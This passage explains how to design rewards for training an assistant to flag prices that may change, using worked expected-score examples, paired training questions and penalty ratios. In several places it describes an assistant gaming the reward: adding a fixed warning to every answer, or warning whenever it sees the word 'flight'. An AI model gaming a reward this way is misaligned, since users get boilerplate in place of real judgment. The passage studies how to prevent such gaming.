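A trainer who rewards an assistant just for mentioning uncertainty will probably get a fixed sentence in every answer, much like the past-performance disclaimer that did so little for investors. Suppose that 30% of training questions involve a figure that needs a notice, and that the assistant earns 1 point for including one there and loses nothing for including one elsewhere. An assistant that always adds a notice earns an average of 0.30 points per question, while one that judges each case and is right 90% of the time earns only 0.27.

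Subtracting a point for each needless warning changes the result. An assistant that always warns now averages −0.40, and one that never warns averages 0. The assistant that is right 90% of the time averages 0.20, so it does best.

The penalty works only if enough of the training questions involve stable figures. If only 10% did, an assistant that always warned would average 0.80, the same as one that judged correctly 90% of the time. With pairs, exactly half of the questions need a notice, so an assistant that always or never warns would average 0, while one that is right 90% of the time would average 0.40.

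The assistant could still learn to respond to superficial clues. If every changing figure in training were an air fare and every stable one a postage rate, it could get a perfect score by warning whenever it saw the word "flight". It might then warn about a fare that the airline has agreed to hold. Paired questions make this shortcut harder to learn because both mention the same kind of ticket and the same price, so the assistant has to check whether the fare is being held.

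Specific wording can become repetitive too. Liu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat itself, and that common measures of how well hedges match confidence don't penalise repetition. This is one reason they trained the confidence scores first and chose the words in a separate step. Human evaluators preferred the resulting wording to an earlier method's in at least 95% of comparisons on each of variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. For prices, a little repetition does no harm if the details change, because a user can learn to look for "was $42 at 10:15" in the same place every time.

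The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose the trainer uses the later price to decide whether a warning was needed, and the reward for a needed warning equals the penalty for a needless one. The assistant would then do best by warning only when a change is more likely than not. It would give no warning about a fare with a 30% chance of rising before tonight, although many buyers would want one. If the reward were five times the penalty, the assistant would do best by warning whenever the chance of a change was above one in six. The trainer would have to choose that ratio based on what a missed warning costs the user, which is likely to be much more for a mortgage than for a $42 train ticket.
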